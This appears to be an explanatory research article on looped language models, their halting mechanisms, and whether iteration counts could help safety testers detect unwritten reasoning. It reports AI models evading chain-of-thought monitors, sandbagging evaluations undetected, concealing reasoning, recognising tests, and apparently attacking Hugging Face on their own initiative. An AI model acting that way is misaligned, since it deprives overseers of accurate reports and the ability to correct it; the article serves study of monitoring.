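# Iteration Counts and Halting in Recurrent-Depth Models as Evidence in Safety Testing

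## What recurrent-depth models are and why testers look at their iterations

A recurrent-depth model, or looped model, is a language model that applies one shared block of layers several times before it produces each token (a word or a piece of a word). Each application is an iteration. This design gives a model more computation per token without more parameters, but the extra computation produces no text. People who test models for dangerous behaviour rely heavily on text, above all on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They look at iterations because the number a model uses, or the point at which its prediction stops changing, might reveal that it worked something out without writing it down.

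### One pass and a repeated pass

An ordinary transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and sends it through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result. After the last layer, an output head converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again for the next. Every layer has its own weights and runs once per token, so a 60-layer model runs the same 60 layers in sequence whether the token is a comma or the last digit of a hard sum.

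Recurrent-depth models relax that limit by repeatedly applying one update rule, h(k+1) = f(h(k), x), where x is the prompt in numerical form, h(k) is the hidden state after k iterations, and f is the shared block. Because f keeps the same weights, k can grow while the model stays the same size. Some designs put a few layers before the loop and a few after it.

Huginn, the model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has all three parts. Its computation for a given number of iterations r runs as follows:

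- e = P(x): two entry layers turn the prompt into an embedding e.
- s(0) ~ N(0, σ²I): the state starts as random noise.
- s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i from 1 to r: a block of four layers takes the embedding and the old state and returns a new state.
- p = C(s(r)): two exit layers turn the last state into next-token probabilities.

The model has only eight layers in memory, but at 32 iterations a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, counting repeats. During training, the team drew a random iteration count for each sequence so that the finished model would work at many different counts. They used a long-tailed distribution, which occasionally produced far larger counts.

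Huginn answers more questions correctly when it runs more iterations. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 34.9% with one iteration, 65.1% with eight, 69.5% with 16 and 69.9% with 32, so most of the gain came in the first eight iterations and almost none after the sixteenth. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, it scored zero with one iteration, even though the test format let it write out its reasoning, and between 35% and 42% with 32, depending on the rule for matching answers.

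Ouro is the other standard example. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Ouro has no separate entry or exit layers beyond the token embedding and the output head, and it runs the entire stack between them four times. With a single iteration, it is an ordinary transformer. The output head can produce a prediction after every iteration, and a halting head, which is a small trained layer, gives the probability of stopping there.

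Zhu and colleagues point out that people describe such models in two ways. Some treat looping as a way to save parameters, since the model reuses the same weights instead of storing more layers. Others treat each iteration as a step of latent reasoning, which is reasoning without words. Both descriptions fit the same computation, but a safety tester would badly want to see the iteration count under the second, whereas under the first it is about as informative as the number of layers in the model.

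The two models also take in the prompt differently. Huginn is a re-read loop, meaning the block receives the prompt's embedding again at every iteration. The embedding is joined to the current state, and a learned matrix compresses the pair back to normal width. Because the state starts as noise, the prompt can enter only through this repeated input. Ouro is a carry loop, meaning the prompt enters once, as the starting state. After that the rule shortens to h(k+1) = f(h(k)), so the fourth iteration can use only the information about the prompt that the first three preserved.

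Geiping and colleagues chose re-reading and a random start because earlier work had found that the combination stabilises the loop and moves the state towards the same resting point wherever it starts. The type of loop affects what a tester can infer from when a state settles. In a re-read loop, a settled state is plausibly the block's result for that particular prompt. In a carry loop, a late change might mean that the block is still doing useful computation or that the state is losing information about the prompt. Testers should not assume that a pattern found in one kind of loop will appear in the other.

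### What happens between two written tokens

Reasoning models can compute for longer by writing a chain of thought, a working-out in ordinary language, before they answer. Each written token becomes input for the next, so a long calculation produces readable text along the way. Iterations instead add computation between one written token and the next. A forum essay of September 2026, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, describes this as recurrence along the depth of the model, in which information from hidden states passes between token positions only through attention, as in any transformer.

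Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the model does eight layers of processing to produce one token.

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person, or more often a second model, reads the written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* that the company has made this method its primary bet because training rewards the outcome of the reasoning and leaves the reasoning itself unsupervised, so the model has no direct incentive to keep misaligned aims out of the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, recommends more research on the method but acknowledges that it misses some misbehaviour.

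In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

Schulz (2025) sketches a two-step safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without its chain of thought, and then that any dangerous capability that does depend on the chain of thought is detectable there. Hidden iterations undermine the first step because they add computation between tokens, which lets the model do more without writing out its reasoning. Schulz lists "neuralese", or reasoning in internal vectors instead of words, as one of two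 main threats to the method.

People disagree about how worrying looping is for this reason. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the reassuring view with an evil plot that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model that must write something down every 100 layers will reveal parts of the plot in its text. A model that loops 100 layers ten times will not, but neither will an ordinary model with 1,000 layers. On this view, the concern is total depth, whether it comes from looping or from additional layers.

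The forum essay accepts this for two models of equal depth but still treats the looped one as more worrying. Extra ordinary layers make training slower and more expensive, and developers can't add them afterwards. But they can train a looped model at a low iteration count and try raising the count later. The distinction seems right, since Huginn's scores come from one set of weights run at different counts.

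*Correction: the last sentence above should read, "The published results bear out that asymmetry: Huginn's scores at one, eight and 32 iterations all come from a single set of weights."*

No one knows how much depth is too much, either. Fabien Roger, cited in the essay, counts a model as reasoning mainly in text if it can perform at most 100,000 serial operations without going through words. He estimates that one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so his limit would allow about 250 loops. Geoffrey Irving thinks such a limit is worthless. The circuit-complexity experts he has asked agree that bounding depth achieves much only if the bound is very low, and he calls a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound". The essay's guess is that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to devise a robust way of forging its tool records unseen, and that ten or twenty times might be enough.

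### Recognising a test, and failing one on purpose

Testers are especially interested in what happens between tokens because of two behaviours. The first is test recognition, or evaluation awareness, which is a model's internal or stated distinction between being evaluated and being in real use. For example, an agent working in a company's files might notice that every employee has the same surname, and write in its chain of thought that the company is probably invented and that someone is grading its next step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this sort of written reasoning "verbalized metagaming". OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to stress that it measures only what the model verbalizes, so it would not count an agent that reached the same conclusion without writing it down.

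Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on a test by a model able to do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that Astra can sandbag but little evidence that it is inclined to. Still, a monitor that reads text failed to detect sandbagging, and a tester might want a second instrument for that task.

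### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Astra also made recurrent depth a public controversy. On 1 September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used the technique in the model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the claim rested on one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Pachocki replied in a post within hours that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he did not deny the looping. When Hashim's publication asked for more, OpenAI referred it to the same post, although Kahn reports that Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture in future.

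Pachocki's figure limits depth but doesn't determine the number of iterations. Huginn reaches 132 layers by running a four-layer block 32 times between its entry and exit layers. With a 64-layer block, it would reach the same depth in two iterations. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the statement is also consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

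Outsiders have guessed at the number of loops. The forum essay infers three to four from Pachocki's statement, and Astral Codex Ten supposes two to four. The layer numbers that Astral Codex Ten gives for GPT-4 and Astra are made up for illustration.

OpenAI's later publications discuss monitoring at length but say very little about loops. The safety overview of 3 September reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to put incriminating information there, but the overview does not mention recurrence. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Three days after the overview, Pachocki published an essay that gave no iteration count but listed three causes of the general decline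 in monitorability: reasoning now mixes with communication and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter without any written reasoning.

The evidence does not yet show that the loops caused the drop. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues against blaming them in an article that appeared in Chinese as 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. He says a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. Within the GPT-5.6 family, he notes, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded from this that Sol was harder to interpret. His argument explains shorter reasoning better than it explains Astra's improved control over what it writes. Worry about hidden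 reasoning has also persisted. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October had raised concerns about models gaining a new capacity to conceal their thinking. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

### The number a tester would read

Even with access to a looped model's internals, a tester may learn nothing from the most obvious measurement, the number of iterations the model ran for a given token. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn's standard benchmarks at fixed counts and treated early stopping as an optional extra. When the operator fixes the count at 32, the model makes no stopping decision, and the log shows 32 for every token of every prompt.

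The way the prediction settles can still vary in such a run. A tester could decode the state after each iteration and record when the most likely next token last changes, or how much the state still changes in late iterations. Where an exit rule lets tokens stop early, the number of iterations depends on both the prompt and the threshold the operator set. The count may also be very coarse. With a cap of four iterations, as in Ouro and in the highest guesses about Astra, it has four possible values and can convey at most two bits per token.

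Anyone who proposes to use iterations as evidence in a safety test has to say whether the tester would read the number of iterations the model ran, the stopping point its halting head indicated, or the iteration at which its prediction settled. They also have to say whether that number would be evidence of unseen deliberation, recognition of the test, deliberate underperformance, or only a next word that was hard to predict.

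## How these models decide when to stop

The shared block of a recurrent-depth model can always run once more, so the developer has to set when the loop ends. The simplest choice is a fixed number of iterations, as in Huginn's benchmark runs. Alternatively, the developer can add a rule that may end the loop early for a given token. Some rules use the output of a trained halting head, and others compare what the model produced at successive iterations.

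### Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet

Halting heads predate large language models. Alex Graves introduced Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), which uses one, for recurrent neural networks in 2016. The head produces a stopping probability at each iteration, and the loop ends once these probabilities add up to nearly one. The output layers then receive a weighted average of the states from those iterations. The training loss includes a "ponder cost", a penalty on the number of iterations the model runs for each token.

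Setting that penalty so that the count varies is hard. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained small ACT language models with a cap of eight iterations and tried seven penalty weights. At the two lowest weights, tokens ran close to eight iterations on average. At the three highest, every token stopped after the first iteration under any threshold of 95% or less. Only the two weights in between made the count vary much. A tester could have learned from the other five models' counts how the developer had set the penalty, but nothing about the prompts.

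PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell published in 2021, turns the head's outputs into a probability distribution over stopping times. Ouro and several other looped language models use versions of it. Write λ(k) for the head's output after iteration k, meaning the probability that the token stops there if it is still running, and T for the cap. Then:

- p(k) = λ(k) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(k−1)), for k below T: the probability that the token stops at exactly iteration k.
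- p(T) = (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(T−1)): whatever probability is left goes to the last iteration.
- E[N] = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + T × p(T): the expected halting steps.

If the cap is four iterations and the head outputs 0.5 after each of the first three, the token stops at the first iteration with probability 0.5, the second with 0.25, the third with 0.125, and the fourth with the remaining 0.125. The expected halting step is (1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.25) + (3 × 0.125) + (4 × 0.125) = 1.875.

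A token must run a whole number of iterations, not 1.875, so the model still needs an exit rule. PonderNet draws the stopping iteration at random from the distribution. The average number of steps over many draws matches the expected halting steps, but the same token can stop at the first iteration in one run and at the fourth in the next. ACT and Ouro instead use a cumulative rule, which stops the token at the first iteration k for which p(1) + … + p(k) reaches a threshold q. This rule stops a given token at the same iteration in every run.

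In the example, the running totals are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. The token stops at the second iteration under a 70% rule but runs all four under a 90% rule, because the total after three is 87.5%. The head's output is identical in both cases. The cumulative rule picks a percentile of the distribution, which can be far from the average when much of the probability is on the last iteration.

The expected halting steps also depend on the cap. If the operator lowers the cap to three in the same example, the leftover probability is assigned to the third iteration and the average falls to 1.75. Wu and colleagues trained a model with a cap of 16. Its average was about 5.0 when they ran it with a cap of eight and about 5.6 with a cap of 16.

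### Ouro's two-stage exit gate

Ouro's exit gate uses these formulas and the cumulative rule. Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages, which give the stopping probabilities slightly different meanings.

In the first stage the gate learns alongside the language model. Each iteration's prediction has its own loss ℓ(k), or prediction error. Training minimises

L = p(1) × ℓ(1) + … + p(T) × ℓ(T) − β × H(p),

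where H(p) is the entropy of the stopping distribution, a quantity that is largest when the probability is spread evenly. The entropy term is there to prevent a feedback loop. Later iterations usually predict a little better, so training shifts probability towards them. They then carry more weight in the loss and improve further, which attracts still more probability, until the gate puts everything on the last iteration. Rewarding entropy is mathematically the same as pulling the gate towards a uniform prior, a default distribution that favours no iteration over another. PonderNet used a geometric prior, which favours early stops.

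The team began with eight iterations, but the loss spiked, so it cut the cap to four to stabilize training. It also lowered β from 0.1 to 0.05, partly to let the gate move further from the uniform prior.

In the second stage the team froze the language model and trained only the gate, using the improvement that each iteration had actually brought:

- I(k) = max(0, ℓ(k−1) − ℓ(k)): how much iteration k reduced the loss.
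- w(k) = σ(50 × (I(k) − 0.005)): the target probability of continuing, where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The gate learns to match its probability of continuing, 1 − λ(k), to a target w(k), which is close to one after a large improvement. Improvement can't be negative, so the target never falls below σ(−0.25), or about 0.44, although Zhu and colleagues describe a target near zero as the signal to exit. Even a gate that matched its targets perfectly would have a stopping probability of only 0.56 after an iteration with no improvement. Two such iterations in a row would raise the cumulative stopping probability from zero to about 81%, still below a 90% threshold. With a strict threshold, the gate may therefore keep processing a token well after its prediction has stopped improving.

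With the extra stage, the gate reached about 66% accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at an average of 2.5 iterations, compared with about 64% after the first stage alone. But a rule that needs no training, which stops when the hidden state moves less than a set distance in one iteration, was within one or two percentage points of the fully trained gate at an average of two to three iterations.

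Both training stages train the gate to judge gains in next-token prediction. Neither stage labels whether the text is a test or whether the model is reasoning about something it will not write down. If the gate's output correlates with either factor, that is because the factor happens to affect how the prediction improves.

### Stopping without a trained head

Huginn has no halting head. Geiping and colleagues stop a token when its prediction has almost ceased to change, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary,

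KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v)), summed over every token v.

After each iteration, the system decodes the state into next-token probabilities and measures their divergence from the previous iteration's probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The system stops once the divergence falls below a threshold, which was 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the published MMLU runs.

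That is a strict standard. Suppose the model is choosing between only two words and gives the first a probability of 89% after one iteration and 90% after the next. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the model keeps iterating on that token. If the probability moves from 89.5% to 90%, the divergence is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, and the model stops.

The rule works on each token separately and requires no training, so a tester could apply it to any looped model that allows decoding between iterations. The iteration count depends on the starting state. Huginn usually starts from a random state, but Geiping and colleagues also tried reusing earlier states. On some MMLU subjects, including philosophy, some tokens then converged quickly and the average number of steps fell.

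*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) proposes another training-free rule, based on the geometry of the hidden states instead of the predictions. Let d(k) = h(k) − h(k−1) be the step the state takes in iteration k. A distance rule like the one tried on Ouro stops when the length of d(k) is small. The geometric rule stops when the second difference, d(k) − d(k−1), is small, meaning that each step is nearly the same as the last. It doesn't require decoding a prediction at every iteration. The geometric and distance rules can give different results, because a state drifting steadily in one direction has a second difference of zero while it is still moving.

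### The iterations a head predicts and the iterations a token runs

Developers commonly report a halting head's savings as an average number of iterations per token. Wu and colleagues at Apple tested whether that average describes what a model does. They pretrained more than 100 models from scratch, in four sizes from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on two bodies of text, with three random seeds for most configurations. The halting models could run at most eight iterations unless stated otherwise. The researchers mainly compared them with a looped model of the same size that had no halting head, which was trained on randomly drawn iteration counts and then run at a fixed count. They measured quality in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, where lower is better.

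They compared two ways of training a head that gives the probability of stopping at each iteration. Under the mixture loss, the model averages its states from all iterations, weighted by the stopping probabilities, and is scored on the single prediction decoded from that average. The per-step loss scores the prediction from every iteration and weights each score by the probability of stopping there. Both losses include a penalty, with weight β, for departing from a geometric prior in which each iteration has three quarters of the probability of the one before. The prior's mean is about three iterations.

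Heads trained on the mixture loss predicted 3.6 to 3.8 iterations per token, depending on model size. But when each token ran until its cumulative halting probability reached 90%, tokens took 7.6 to 7.9 iterations. Wu and colleagues illustrate the cause with a token that has an expected halting step of 3.7 but an 18% probability of halting at the eighth and last iteration. Its cumulative probability is only 82% after seven iterations, so it runs all eight. The prior doesn't explain that late probability, because a head that matched the prior exactly would reach 90% at the sixth iteration.

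The operator could lower the threshold to force earlier stops, but quality then drops sharply. With a 50% threshold, the 370-million-parameter model ran about three iterations and scored 0.17 bits per byte worse than the headless model run for the same number of iterations. For comparison, the smallest and largest models in the study differ by 0.24 bits per byte.

The mixture loss causes this because it never scores the state of any single iteration, and a model that stops early has only the states computed so far. When Wu and colleagues ran all eight iterations and decoded only the last state, the mixture-trained models were 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte worse. Decoding only the last state made no material difference to models trained on the per-step loss.

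But per-step scoring alone was not enough. With a weak prior (β = 0.01), the halting probabilities still shifted toward later steps, much as Zhu and colleagues describe. In one 140-million-parameter run, the expected halting step rose from about 3.0 to 5.6 over the first 9,000 training steps. In the finished model, tokens ran for more than six iterations even under a rule that required a cumulative halting probability of only 5%.

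A prior ten times stronger solved the problem by keeping enough weight on the early iterations for training to improve them. With β = 0.1 and a 30% rule, the 370-million-parameter model predicted about 4.1 iterations and ran about 2.8. Its head therefore predicted nearly 50% too many iterations, whereas the mixture-trained head predicted only about half of what its tokens ran, so a tester can't use a standard correction to convert expected halting steps into realized steps. At 140 million parameters, raising β tenfold again made the head stop every token at practically the same shallow iteration, which left hardly any variation to measure.

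When a server handles many sequences together, the batch has its own iteration count, a third number, because it has to keep running until its slowest token stops. With 32 sequences, the 370-million-parameter model ran about 4.4 iterations per pass, although its average token needed 2.8.

| Model and exit rule | Expected halting steps | Realized steps | Iterations in a pass of 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
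| 370M, mixture loss, 90% rule | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| 370M, per-step loss with strong prior, 30% rule | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Ouro 2.6B, 50% rule | 3.4 | 3.55 | 3.96 |

The model keeps processing stopped tokens along with the rest of the batch, but it takes their predictions from the iteration at which they stopped. A log of executed iterations therefore records the count for the slowest token in the batch, which may belong to another user's prompt. Ouro's released code runs all four iterations for every token before choosing which state to use, so its execution log always shows four, even when the gate selects a state from an earlier iteration.

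Batching also removes most of the practical benefit. When Wu and colleagues scored whole texts at once, the per-step models beat the headless ones by about 0.02 bits per byte at equal average iterations. When they counted the iterations a batch of 32 actually ran, the two tied at 140 and 370 million parameters, and the per-step model led by 0.003 bits per byte at 770 million.

Generating one sequence at a time avoids the wait but creates another problem. Attention reads stored vectors, called keys and values, from earlier positions, and a looped model stores a separate set at each iteration. If a token stops at the third iteration, later tokens have nothing to read from it at the sixth. If the system leaves those entries empty, the per-step models perform worse than the headless ones. If it fills them with the token's last computed keys and values, as Geiping and colleagues do with Huginn,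 the per-step models keep nearly all of their advantage. Early stopping can therefore change the text that follows as well as the computation needed to produce it, so a tester should not assume that a model behaves the same way with early exits as it does at full depth.

Wu and colleagues also propose that developers check how much quality a model loses by running fewer iterations before they train a halting head, because the head can gain no more than that. In their models, the gain could be at most about 0.03 bits per byte for a head aiming at three iterations, or about 0.01 in batches of 32. A developer who sees such small gains may decide against a halting head, and the tester would then have no gate to read. The result might differ for other models. The largest model in the study had 1.3 billion parameters, the per-step results stop at 770 million, and Ouro loses far more quality than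 these models do when it runs fewer iterations.

### Whether the gate picks the right tokens

A halting head might save little computation and still carry information about which tokens need more of it. Wu and colleagues tested this by keeping the iteration counts their rule had chosen but assigning them to tokens at random. At 140 million parameters, this raised the loss by 0.008 bits per byte, about two fifths of the model's lead. The rest of the lead came from the model's better performance at shallow depths in general.

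Ouro's gate does much better on this point. Under a 5% rule, which spreads the stops widely, its choices improved the 2.6-billion-parameter model's predictions by 0.30 bits per byte compared with blindly assigning the same average number of iterations. The table gives the average loss per token in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) for tokens grouped by where the gate stopped them.

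| Gate stopped at | Share of tokens | Loss after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 30.6% | 4.02 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 38.8% | 7.21 | 4.94 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 12.1% | 8.34 | 7.40 | 5.08 | 3.94 |

In the groups that ran more than one iteration, the last iteration before the gate stopped reduced the loss by between 1.1 and 1.7 nats. Another iteration, where one was available, would have reduced it by less than 0.05 nats. So the gate stops close to the point where further iterations bring little improvement. The table also shows that, in ordinary text, the tokens that get long runs are mostly those that are hard to predict. Even after all four iterations, these tokens had six times the loss of those that stopped after one.

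Rounding can make a model stop early regardless of the text. Ouro's code computes the running total in a 16-bit number format that rounds heavily. When Wu and colleagues ran the 2.6-billion-parameter model under the 5% rule on text divided into 1,288 chunks, the first token stopped at the first iteration in 1,244 of them. It almost never stopped early in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The researchers found similar early stopping in their own models and traced it to the rounding, which can push the total to exactly one at the first iteration.

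### Learned gates against simple readouts

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, ask whether a model needs a learned gate. They separate the trajectory, which is the sequence of hidden states the model passes through, from the readout, which is any rule that picks a stopping point on that trajectory. A gate usually combines the two. In joint training, the gate's probabilities serve as the readout and also set each iteration's weight in the loss, so a badly placed gate can degrade the states it has to choose from.

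To separate the two, they trained small models on MANO, a synthetic task in which the model evaluates arithmetic expressions of up to ten operations, modulo 23. The models had four layers and ran for at most six iterations. Some were trained with a gate, and the rest were trained without one, using a loss that gave each iteration a fixed weight, the same for every input. After training, the team added a simple readout to the gateless models to determine when to stop. Confidence readouts stop when the model's confidence in its answer is high enough, for example when its top choice leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin. Convergence readouts stop when the prediction or the hidden state has nearly stopped changing.

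The gateless models clearly outperformed the gated ones. With fixed weights that favoured early iterations, a margin readout reached 95% accuracy at an average of 1.4 iterations and 99% at under 1.6. Under the same prior, a simple gate needed 2.8 iterations for 95%, and a gate with a small network inside it needed 3.6. Neither gated model reached 98%. The comparison slightly favoured the gates, since the team picked the best-performing β for them and used only one readout for the gateless models.

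The team then froze several trained models and fitted new gates to their states. The new gates worked well on states from fixed-weight training, but did no better than the original gate on states from joint training. The limit was therefore in the states, and a better stopping rule could not fix it. Wu and colleagues reached a consistent result by a different method: weighting the loss by the head's own probabilities gives the early iterations too little training signal unless something keeps those weights from shifting.

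Results on the released Ouro models were much closer. Popescu and colleagues compared the gate with the best simple readout on six benchmarks at both model sizes, for 12 comparisons. The simple readout was more accurate in five and used fewer iterations in seven, but it was better on both measures in only three. Many of the accuracy differences are a few tenths of a point from single runs, so they are weak evidence that either method is better. The results do show that much of the stopping information is available in the trajectory itself, so a tester who can decode a looped model's intermediate states doesn't have to depend on the developer's trained gate.

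Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro's second training stage, which trains the gate on realised improvement, made the gate better. But Popescu and colleagues found in tests on the frozen MANO models that a similar objective made gates stop later than PonderNet's objective did, with no gain in accuracy. The tasks and models differ too much to tell which result would hold elsewhere.

### Four measures of when a token is finished

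Work on looped models uses several measures that sound alike, and all of them can pass for "the number of iterations the model needed".

| Measure | How to find it | What it depends on besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gate stop | First iteration at which the halting probabilities add up to the threshold | How the developer trained the head, the threshold |
| Prediction convergence | First iteration whose prediction barely differs from the previous one | The KL threshold |
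| Decision iteration | First iteration after which the most likely next token never changes again | The cap |
| Settled state | Late changes in the hidden state are small compared with early ones | The distance measure and the meaning of "small" |

Suppose a model has a cap of six iterations and only two candidate words. It gives the correct word a probability of 40% after the first iteration, 70% after the second, 90% after the third and 90.5% after the fourth, and the ranking doesn't change afterward. The decision iteration is the second, when the correct word takes a lead that it keeps. Prediction convergence comes at the fourth under Huginn's threshold. If a halting head outputs 0.4 after every iteration, a 90% rule stops the token at the fifth, when the cumulative halting probability reaches 92%. The hidden state might still be changing at the sixth, in directions that don't affect the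 output layers' predictions.

A convergence rule may also stop a token before its decision iteration. When two words are nearly tied, a shift of a fraction of a percentage point can change which one leads. The KL divergence for such a shift is tiny, so the rule may stop on a word that would have lost the lead one iteration later.

The decision iteration is the only one of the four that needs a complete run, because the leading word could change again at any point before the model reaches its cap. It therefore can't serve as an exit rule, and even after a complete run, a higher cap might reveal another change. But it requires no trained head or threshold.

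Measurements on real models confirm that these quantities settle at different iterations. On one gateless MANO model with a cap of six iterations, Popescu and colleagues compared three readouts that all kept accuracy at 99.5% or above. The model stopped after an average of 1.26 iterations with the confidence readout, 2.32 with the KL readout and 5.80 with the readout that measured hidden-state movement. The team tuned each threshold separately, which may explain some of the spread, but the answer was evidently usable long before the hidden state stopped moving.

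The gap between the gate's stopping point and the others also varies. In the larger Ouro model on ARC-Easy, the gate and a readout based on the direction of the hidden state both reached 87.2% accuracy, but the gate stopped slightly earlier, at 3.68 iterations against 3.92. In the smaller model on HellaSwag, which tests the choice of plausible sentence endings, the gate stopped later, at 3.94 iterations against 3.13 for a readout based on how far the hidden state moved, with almost identical accuracy.

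## Three views of what an iteration count shows

When a looped model runs more iterations on one token than on another, some people take the extra iterations as a sign of hidden thinking. Others attribute them to how the developer trained and configured the model and to how predictable the next word was. A third, more modest view is that the count means nothing alone but can be useful in a comparison. The numbered arguments below are reconstructions, because most of the research they draw on is about efficiency rather than safety testing.

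### The count as a trace of hidden thinking

This view starts with what designers say about their models. Geiping and colleagues open their paper by observing that people spend more mental effort on some problems than on others, and they say that Huginn learned to solve easy problems with fewer iterations than hard ones. Zhu and colleagues want Ouro to choose its number of iterations for each token, so that easy inputs cost little and hard ones get more computation. The safety argument extends these claims:

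1. A looped model runs more iterations, or settles later, when the input is harder.
2. Those iterations do work that affects the answer.
3. Recognising a test is extra work, because the model has to pick up cues and draw a conclusion from them as well as do the task. Sandbagging is also extra work, because the model has to find the right answer and then replace it.
4. If this work doesn't appear in the chain of thought, it takes place in the iterations.
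5. So when a token takes more iterations than the visible task calls for, that is evidence of unseen deliberation, and possibly of test recognition or sandbagging.

The designers assert only the first two steps. They claim that their models allocate computation efficiently, not that an iteration count can detect deception. Zhu and colleagues come closest with a screening proposal. Their system would draft tokens from an early iteration, run a safety check on the draft, and halt or reroute the response before the user saw any of it. But that check would be based on the content of the draft, not on the number of iterations.

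Zhu and colleagues support the second step with a test of whether Ouro's latent reasoning determines its answers. They had the smaller model judge whether the two questions in each of 1,000 Quora question pairs meant the same thing. Its judgements after the second and fourth iterations matched in only 36.1% of pairs, and they take this as evidence that the model was still working out its answers after the second iteration. However, two unrelated sets of guesses, each split evenly between "same" and "different", would agree about half the time. Agreement this far below half suggests that the model answered "same" more often at one iteration and "different" more often at the other. That could be a shift in its default answer rather than a reconsideration of each pair.

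Geiping and colleagues use the word "deliberate" to describe a plot for one unsafe question, in which Huginn's hidden state converged slowly at the key words and at the start of the reply. The word is their interpretation of the distance they measured between each state and an approximate resting point.

The fourth step is the weakest. Each iteration of the larger Ouro model passes through 48 layers, which might be enough for the model to recognise a test without extra iterations. Huginn's block has only four layers, so another step of reasoning is more likely to require another iteration. The model might also recognise the test while it processes the prompt, and attention could then carry the conclusion to later tokens. A tester who looked only at the answer tokens would miss the extra computation.

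### The precedent from human response times

Much of the appeal of the third step comes from research on people. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) pooled 114 computerized studies with 3,307 participants and found that lies took longer than truths. After correction for publication bias, the difference was about one standard deviation (d = 1.049), a large effect in psychology. None of the studies found that truths took significantly longer. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues) also found that people told the truth faster than they lied, across 21 studies with 792 participants.

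The usual explanation for why lying takes people longer closely resembles the argument about sandbagging. A liar has to keep the truth in mind, hold it back and produce something else. Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, separated the effects of some of these steps by having people either name the colour of a square or lie about it. Lying added more time when people had several possible lies to choose from than when they had one. It also added more when people were told to lie than when they chose to. If the same held for models, instructing a model to underperform would produce a larger effect than a model sandbagging on its own initiative.

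Test recognition also has a human parallel. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* describes an experiment by Seymour and colleagues in which participants committed a mock crime and then pressed keys to indicate whether they recognised words. By comparing response times for details of the crime with those for irrelevant words, the researchers correctly classified 89% of the guilty participants. But Suchotzki and colleagues note that response times in such tests seem to reflect mainly the effort of holding back a response. A model that recognises a test has no response to hold back unless someone asks it about the test or it changes its answer.

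The human effect also depends heavily on laboratory conditions. Two earlier meta-analyses of interviews found differences of only d = 0.02 and d = 0.13, neither significant. Researchers in those studies often used stopwatches and took very few measurements, whereas Verschuere and others recommend at least about 20 each for lies and truths. Suchotzki and colleagues add that no response is unique to lying, so a lie test always needs a baseline. Their own analysis compares each person's lies with that person's truths.

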